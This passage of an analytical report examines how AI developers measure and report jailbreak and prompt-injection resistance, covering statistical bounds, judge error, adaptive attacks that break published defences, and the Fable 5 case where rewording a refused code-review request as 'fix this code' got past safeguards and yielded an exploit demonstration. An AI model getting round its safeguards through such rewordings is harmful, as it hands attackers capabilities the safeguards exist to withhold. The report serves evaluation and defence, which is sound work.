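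A developer's own figures sometimes mix two units, such as prompts and responses. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, where Anthropic reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that concerns users because they receive responses.

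### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Red teamers read each answer and adjust the next prompt, so their attempts depend on one another. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the tester sent a hundred prompts. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count each prompt as a trial.

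Trajectory Labs searched for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1 and found none in 6,500 requests. Applying the rule of three to those requests would give a meaningless bound of 0.05%. The search counts as one campaign, so *n* is 1 and the equation gives 95%. At the usual level of confidence, the clean result therefore rules out only that comparable campaigns succeed more than 95% of the time. Five independent clean campaigns would lower the bound to 45%, and ten to 26%.

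Repeating a campaign with different people is worthwhile because testers vary so much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. A few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. The organisers identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of them one person had written every attack. A developer that hired a team without such a person could easily get a cleaner result from the same model.

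### Positive controls

A clean campaign can still be strong evidence if campaigns of that kind usually succeed against unsafe models and usually fail against acceptable ones. Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and *q*₀ for the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Each independent clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

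With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, that factor is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A single clean campaign is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, the factor is two thirds. Five such clean campaigns multiply the odds by 0.13, a slightly smaller reduction than one clean campaign gives in the first case. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, a clean result provides no evidence.

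A procedure might have a *q*₀ of 0.85 because its judge counts harmless answers as harmful, which makes nearly every model appear to fail. Its attack success rate against unsafe models would look as impressive as the better procedure's. Kaur therefore considers attack success the wrong measure of how good a test is.

To find *q*₁, a developer has to run the test on a model known to be unsafe, called a positive control. Without one, nobody can tell whether a clean result means there was nothing to find or the test was too weak to find it. Developers often have suitable models, such as their helpful-only versions, but according to Kaur, they almost never report how often the test succeeds against these models.

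Some published results contain something close to a positive control. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan's automated attacker never succeeded against the model in computer use with extended thinking on, with or without added safeguards, in 200 attempts at each scenario. The success rates reported for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were very probably 14 scenarios, and zero successes in 14 rules out only that an attacker could breach more than 19% of such scenarios. But the test could clearly find weaknesses of this kind. Without safeguards, the same attacker succeeded in 12 of the 14 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in four against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking off. Anthropic nonetheless called the benchmark saturated and said it would develop stronger attacks.

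The control in the browser test was weaker. With the probes off, the attacks had breached only ten of the 110 scenarios, so the safeguards had little to stop in the other hundred. The clean result therefore rests on roughly ten scenarios. With zero failures in ten, the safeguards' failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

Both *q*₁ and *q*₀ are hard to measure well. If the model being tested recognises the test and behaves better than usual, while the control model does not, the measured *q*₁ will be too high. Measuring *q*₀ requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If no such model exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*₀, which errs on the side of understating the evidence.

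### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each of *K* independent attempts has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, the formula already applied to the coding attacks on Fable 5.1. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. It adds that the formula may not hold when attacks adapt or requests differ in difficulty.

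Anthropic's prompt injection figures from the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 show how far off the formula can be. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to the company's chart as cited in Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The next table compares these figures with two simple models.

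| Attempts | Reported | Every target yields 4.7% of the time | 37% of targets never yield; the rest yield 7.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The targets were not all equally hard. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success on every target, a hundred attempts would almost always include at least one success, but on more than a third of the targets every attempt failed. The 4.7% average must therefore combine targets where attempts succeed fairly often with others where they succeed very rarely or never. The last column shows that splitting the targets into just two groups reproduces all three figures, although this doesn't prove that the real split looks like that.

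On that split, a system like those in the more vulnerable group would have a 54% chance of a breach over ten attempts, compared with the reported 33.6%. The chart does not show which kinds of task belong to which group.

The figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The full benchmark has 4,700 attacks aimed at 44 target behaviours, such as leaking records or making forbidden payments. For the Opus 4.5 test, Gray Swan used attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% as the success rate of a single "very strong" attack, so an ordinary hostile email would probably succeed less often. However, the full benchmark averages only about 107 attacks per behaviour, so a hundred attempts may use nearly all of them.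 A new attack might still break the targets that resisted every attack in the collection.

Other tests of the same model fit this pattern. Anthropic reported that coding attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed about 45% of the time. The attacker could refine its attacks between attempts, which should have made later ones more successful, so the scenarios must have differed enough in difficulty to outweigh that advantage. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, and those successes covered 13 of 37 behaviours. If the attempts and the success rate had been even across behaviours, about 30 would have had at least one success. Part of that gap may reflect how participants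 chose to spend their time.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to forecast how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. The method assumes that success rates across targets follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of targets still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N* raised to the power −α. A small α means that many targets have success rates close to zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less. From 100 attempts per target, the paper's best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The paper also found that an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt could overtake it by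 the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by their single-attempt success rates can give the wrong order for repeated attempts.

The Beta curve doesn't fit every case. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports success rates with two peaks, because attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt against some targets and never in a hundred attempts against many others. A single Beta curve could not represent both peaks. The curve doesn't fit the Opus 4.5 figures well either. If it is matched to the rates at one and a hundred attempts, it predicts about 28% at ten, but Anthropic reported 33.6%.

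*Depth, Not Breadth* also shows how software can make a clean result look more certain than it is. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, resamples the observed results many times. If every result is zero, every resample contains only zeros, and the computed range is 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives the exact upper limit for such a case as 3.6%. That matches a two-sided calculation for zero successes in 100 trials, which is slightly more cautious than the rule of three.

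Results for newer models can be nearly clean but still imprecise. The injection rates Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1, from 0.1% at one attempt to 1.0% at 15, are based on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%, and similarities among the attacks would widen that range. Five successes are also too few to show whether the rate would level off after a hundred attempts, as it seems to have done for Opus 4.5, or keep climbing.

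Repetition is also useful because the same attack can fail and then work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. A tester who tries each attack only once will therefore miss some that work.

### Limits of the analysis

Kaur applies reasoning about zero counts, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983, to the design of AI tests, and does not claim that the mathematics is new. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few measured ones. Fairly large errors in those assumptions would not change the finding that 520 prompts are enough for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and far too few for 1 in 10,000, but they would change percentages such as the 23% chance of detecting an improvement. Kaur chose the campaign values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 as illustrations and did not measure them on any real red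 team.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are compared. The 0.77 comes from comparing a rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. Comparing 1 in 1,000 with no harm at all would give 0.59, the lowest ratio possible for that rate with 520 prompts, and even that is weak evidence.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Similar prompts make a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies. Skilled, adaptive testing might make it stronger evidence by finding rare failures in far fewer attempts than random sampling would need. Kaur treats this as the most important open question about the results. Kaur applies the full calculation only to clean benchmark results and leaves a comparable one for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to future research.

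### What a developer should report

Kaur offers a reporting template to complete once for each model and each category of harm. Combined with the evidence on repeated attempts, it suggests that a developer who reports a clean or nearly clean result should publish:

- the harm and the attacker in question, and whether the testers used a fixed set of prompts or adapted as they went;
- what counts as one trial, with the exact number of trials and successes in that unit, and the number of responses sampled per prompt;
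- how similar the prompts are to one another, and an upper bound on the harm rate that takes this into account;
- how often the same procedure succeeds against a named model known to be unsafe, and an estimate or upper limit for an acceptable one;
- the smallest difference the test was meant to detect, chosen in advance, and its chance of detecting it;
- success rates at several numbers of attempts, separately for each scenario or at least with their spread;
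- how much the result varies between versions of the same attack;
- the strongest conclusion that the numbers support, or a plain statement that the harm is too rare for a clean result to settle.

Different versions of an attack may work on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. If three versions each succeed on a different 10% of requests, an attacker who tries all three can succeed on 30%, but a developer that reports only the best version's rate would publish 10%.

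Most of this would take developers little effort, since they already have the counts. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures and found only one measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials. The nine date from May 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's injection results for Fable 5.1 are more complete, with rates for both attempts and scenarios. Estimating how often a test would wrongly fail an acceptable model is harder and would usually require new experiments.

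## Why resistance to one attack does not establish resistance to another

A developer who runs one attack against a model many times learns how often that attack works on a set of harmful requests. Real attackers can choose any attack available to them, including ones the developer has never thought of, so their best success rate is that of the most effective available attack. Each rate the developer measures is a lower limit on that best rate, because attackers can always use the tested attack, but it is not an upper limit, because an untested attack may work better. More trials of the same attack estimate its success rate more precisely but provide no information about other attacks.

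The same problem arises with different wordings of a single request. If a model refuses a request in all but one of a million possible wordings, a random sample of 3,000 would miss that one 99.7% of the time. An attacker who finds that wording by following hints in the model's answers can reuse it.

### Four families of attack on three models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares the success rates of different attacks on three Anthropic models. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first published the study in June 2026 and later extended it to Claude Fable 5.1. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including privacy and child safety.

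The study used four families of jailbreak. Fixed disguises change a request by a set rule, such as encoding it, while one-shot persuasion rewords it once, for instance with an appeal to authority. Neither method uses the target model's replies. Iterative refinement and tree search are adaptive, because a second language model uses those replies to revise the prompts. Tree search also explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five judge models, each from a different company, then examined them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful.

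| Attack family | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded about 140 times as often per attempt. That ratio somewhat favors tree search, because each tree search sends many prompts and each disguise sends only one. Counting requests instead of attempts partly corrects for this. Franco tried six disguises on every request and confirmed 17 successes against Fable 5. Even if each success was on a different request, the disguises worked on only 0.2% of requests, and tree search worked on at least 23 times as many. For Opus 4.8,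 tree search worked on at least eight times as many requests as the disguises did.

The models' weak points also differed by subject. Attacks combining persuasion and tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware, but never succeeded against Fable 5.1 on those topics. They succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation. Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate was 1.17% for cybersecurity, compared with 13.52% for criminal and economic harms. Good results in the cyber jailbreak tests in Anthropic's card are therefore weak evidence that a model resists attacks involving fraud or manipulation.

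The last row of the table is the fairest comparison of the three models because it covers only the two families that every model faced, with 15,652 attempts against each model on the same requests. In those families, Franco confirmed 902 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 426 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The overall totals for Opus 4.8 (1,315) and Fable 5.1 (1,282) are similar but not directly comparable, because Opus 4.8 faced all four families and Fable 5.1 faced only two.

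Some of Fable 5's advantage comes from empty replies, which cannot be harmful. It returned one to about 44% of those attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so the models look much more alike on that attack. For persuasion, the gap remained, with rates of 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion.

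The answered-only rates should be read with caution, because each model answered a different set of prompts and Fable 5 may not have answered the most dangerous ones. The rate across all attempts is the right measure of how often attackers obtain harmful material. The answered-only rate is more useful to a developer thinking of loosening its safeguards, as Anthropic did for biology in August, because it gives a rough idea of what would happen if the model replied more often.

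The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because the attacker changed. Franco used one model from the open-weight Qwen family to write the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer Qwen model for those on Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker might explain the higher rates. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should have raised all rates by a similar factor, but from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 the persuasion rate rose eighteenfold and the tree-search rate less than twofold. For child-safety requests, the tree-search rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

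That reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Persuasion gives the attacker one try without feedback, so the quality of the writing may matter more than it does in a search that can recover from a poor start. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. The study shows that persuasion works on Fable 5.1, but not that the new release made the model eighteen times easier to persuade. It also leaves out production system prompts and output filters, which would probably lower all the rates.

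### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. This requires a clear definition of success, a specified population of harmful requests, and stated conditions for the attacker, such as the budget. The second, measurement validity, is that the actual prompts and judge must capture those definitions.

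Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The study counted the best of 392 responses to each request for the new method, but only a single response for the older one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the new method could have scored higher through repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

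Badly chosen prompts can also make a rate invalid. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request is counted as failing, even though most people wouldn't call the answer unsafe.

Judge errors are harder to notice. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

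TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. The first figure follows if the judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, and the second if it recognises 76% and wrongly flags 16%. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this gap, because the judge's error rates can differ between them.

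The same problem affects Franco's argument that an identical panel shifts all the rates in the same direction and preserves the gaps between models. That holds only if the panel makes similar errors on each model's answers. Franco kept every judge's vote, so it is possible to recompute the ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 under a different rule.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | Model with the higher rate |
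|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 9.91% | Opus 4.8 |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 9.75% | Opus 4.8 |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 9.35% | Fable 5.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 8.19% | Fable 5.1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 4.11% | Fable 5.1 |

Requiring four votes instead of one removes 45% of the successes against Opus 4.8 but only 17% of those against Fable 5.1, because the judges disagreed more often about Opus 4.8's answers. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the flagged answers, while each of the others confirmed at least 58%, so the four-vote rule often requires all the other judges to agree.

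The gaps at one and two votes are small enough to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about a third of a percentage point if attempts are independent. The two models are therefore roughly equal under lenient counting, but Fable 5.1 is clearly worse under strict counting. A company that wants to avoid even dubious answers might prefer the lenient count, while a regulator concerned with plainly harmful answers might prefer the strict one. A launch post that ranks the two models without stating the counting rule would not help either of them much.

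### Published defences under adaptive attack

Fixed attacks have also misled people who design defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but they usually used a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attack. The new tests used attacks adapted to each defence.

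| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | MELON 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

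MetaSecAlign is a typical case. Known attacks from a public benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, while an automated search succeeded 96% of the time. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who beat every challenge they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search had a 69% success rate, and the participants together had a 100% success rate.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, when testing detectors, let the attacker see the detector's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, so a 96% success rate does not mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 96% of the time.

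Other re-tests had similar results, though the numbers vary. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues broke all eight prompt injection defences it examined, each with a success rate above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the success rate averaged 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had best resisted fixed attacks, which included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. That is well below what Nasr and colleagues achieved, but different attackers and models could easily explain the difference, so neither set of figures is a fixed property of the defences.

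*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026 by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives an unusually clear example of a clean result against one attacker that did not hold against another. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make an agent take a harmless action unrelated to its user's request. Sixteen AI agents shared notes as they searched for a working injection. The researchers repeated the test with four Gemini models as the attacker. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 tries.

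| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Three attackers each failed in all 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. By the rule of three, each result puts an upper bound of about 3% on the share of breakable scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon was then used to attack itself, and it broke 13% of the scenarios within the same limit of 150 tries and 34% within the full budget of 320. Each earlier bound was therefore valid only for the attacker that produced it.

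A system can become easier to attack without changing, because better attacking models become available. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from a public contest between human attackers succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A developer could truthfully publish that figure while a newer automated attacker was succeeding in a third of the scenarios in another test.

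The Google DeepMind figures may overstate customers' exposure, because the researchers switched off the defences that sit outside the Gemini models and because a model that follows a harmless planted instruction might still refuse to steal data. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, acting as the attacker, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89% of these scenarios within 150 tries. It succeeded in only six of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark with openly malicious goals. That test also had the outside defences on and allowed only 25 tries, so it is impossible to tell which change lowered the success rate.

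### Defences that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract secrets from a chatbot's hidden instructions, using an attacker that learned from each round of ten attempts. After 25 rounds, most defences had leaked something but none had failed completely. In longer runs, all five defences that relied on instructions to the model or on screening the user's input gave up secrets, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277. A defence that checked the chatbot's replies before users saw them had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

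That zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter blocks replies that contain text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring program counts a leak only when it finds such text, so the filter had removed almost anything the scorer could detect. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased or encoded secret could get past both. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells this kind of testing.

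Even so, there is good reason to expect rules outside the model to hold up against unfamiliar attacks. Suppose the insurer's software lets the email assistant open only the sender's own records. If the rule works as intended, a claimant cannot get around it by rewording a hidden instruction, because the rule does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Kurakin and colleagues mention two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that apply principles from conventional computer security to the whole agent. A buyer would still have to check which harms the rules cover, because a gap can let data out, as happened with Claude Cowork.

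### Where results carry over

Large differences between models sometimes persist across attacks. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant target against all four Gemini attackers, and Kimi K3 was always much less resistant. The order of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash depended on the attacker, but only a few scenarios in 100 separated them. In Franco's study, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate under every voting rule and against both of the attack families that all three models faced. If one model is much harder to break than another under several quite different attacks, it will probably also do better against a new attack of the same class. There is much less reason to expect this across classes. Grok 4.20, for example, had very different results for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

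Fixed benchmarks are still useful for catching failures. A model that fails against well-known attacks is unlikely to withstand someone who can invent new ones, and developers can easily repeat the same test after every update. Nasr and colleagues consider good performance on automated tests necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

Adaptive testing is better evidence of resistance because it is closer to how an attacker searches for whatever works best, but its value depends on the attacker's skill. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, describes trying to test it with an automated adaptive attack. Against most of the models and defences, the attack never received any reward to learn from. The paper therefore does not report these runs as evidence of robustness, and other developers should do the same when an attack fails this way.

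### Time and effort as a measure

Skilled testers often break every system they try. When their success rate is 100% for every system, the time they need can still show which is harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes one model that took experts 40 times as long to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

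For a buyer or regulator, such figures are often more informative than a benchmark score. They indicate roughly how much skilled work an attacker needs to get a harmful answer, and the testers could change their methods when one failed. They can also show differences between developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The speaker credited improvements mainly to effort and investment in safeguards, not to more capable models.

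The 40-fold figure compares only two models and concerns biological misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute reports rising times only for certain models and kinds of request. The time also depends on who looked for the jailbreak and what they already knew. Above all, it measures how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. If the discoverer publishes the method, the next attacker may need only a few minutes.

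When testers give up without finding anything, the time they spent is a lower limit on the time they would have needed. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, well over the several hours the Institute's testers needed in 2025. This is encouraging, but the firm tested cyber safeguards with different people and methods, so the two figures do not establish a trend. A developer that publishes hours of testing should also report how long the same team took to break an earlier model.

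Independent measurements of this kind may become harder to get. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the Institute until US authorities had tested them. The companies had already launched all three models, so customers could use them before the Institute had tried to break their safeguards.

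## What a reported bypass does to a developer's claim

How much one working attack undermines months of clean test results depends on what the developer had claimed. In June 2026 Anthropic made several claims about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and three days after launch the US government forced the model offline over a reported jailbreak.

### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic wrote in its launch post of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that outsiders in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Contracted red teams had not found one for long agentic tasks either, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and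 it complied with none of them, even when the partner applied any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

Anthropic's 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total red-teaming effort at "thousands of hours". It repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. This time it did not mention the UK institute's progress.

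Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak changed during the month. In the launch post, it meant a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. On 12 June, it meant a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", and by the end of June, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A technique that unlocked every kind of exploit development but no malware would meet the last definition but not the first.

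### The suspension and the return

The reported jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

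*Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use a repair request to locate weaknesses. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June. Its 12 June statement had mentioned only the identification of a few known, minor vulnerabilities.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted the government that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's order arrived late on the afternoon of 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which required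 Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were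 less capable than Mythos.

The government may have had other reasons. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when discussing the jailbreak. It also said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The public has therefore had to judge the finding largely from descriptions by Anthropic and a reviewer it chose. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the order had not had an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

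The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The decision therefore rested at least partly on promises, which are weak evidence that the repaired model resists attack.

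### Whether the bypass was narrow

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside this margin, or sometimes one in the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

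Anthropic's evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon had seen the same behaviour in every leading model it tried, including its own.

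Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass at all, arguing that defenders need a model that finds, fixes and tests. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what Amazon found.

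These comparisons are good evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock. A flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too simple to test whether "fix this code" also gives access to the rarer abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Testing that would require making the same request about code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic described no such test when it restored the model. Sacks's claim that the bypass opened up Mythos's abilities needs the same test, and neither he nor other officials have made one public.

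### What the finding refuted

Most of what Anthropic had said about Fable 5's safeguards survived, partly because the company had worded it carefully.

| Anthropic's statement in June | After Amazon's finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tester had found a universal jailbreak | Stands | The technique unlocked one kind of task |
| Perfect resistance is probably impossible | Stands | Any successful bypass agrees with it |
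| Fable 5 complied with no single harmful requests, even with 30 public techniques | Stands | Amazon asked for repairs, which look harmless |
| Classifiers stopped Fable 5 making "any progress" on exploitation and other offensive tasks | Refuted as a general claim; stands as a result of Anthropic's own tests | Fable 5 wrote one exploit demonstration |
| Safeguards "greatly reduce the likelihood" of misuse | Too loose to refute | Anthropic gave no rate |
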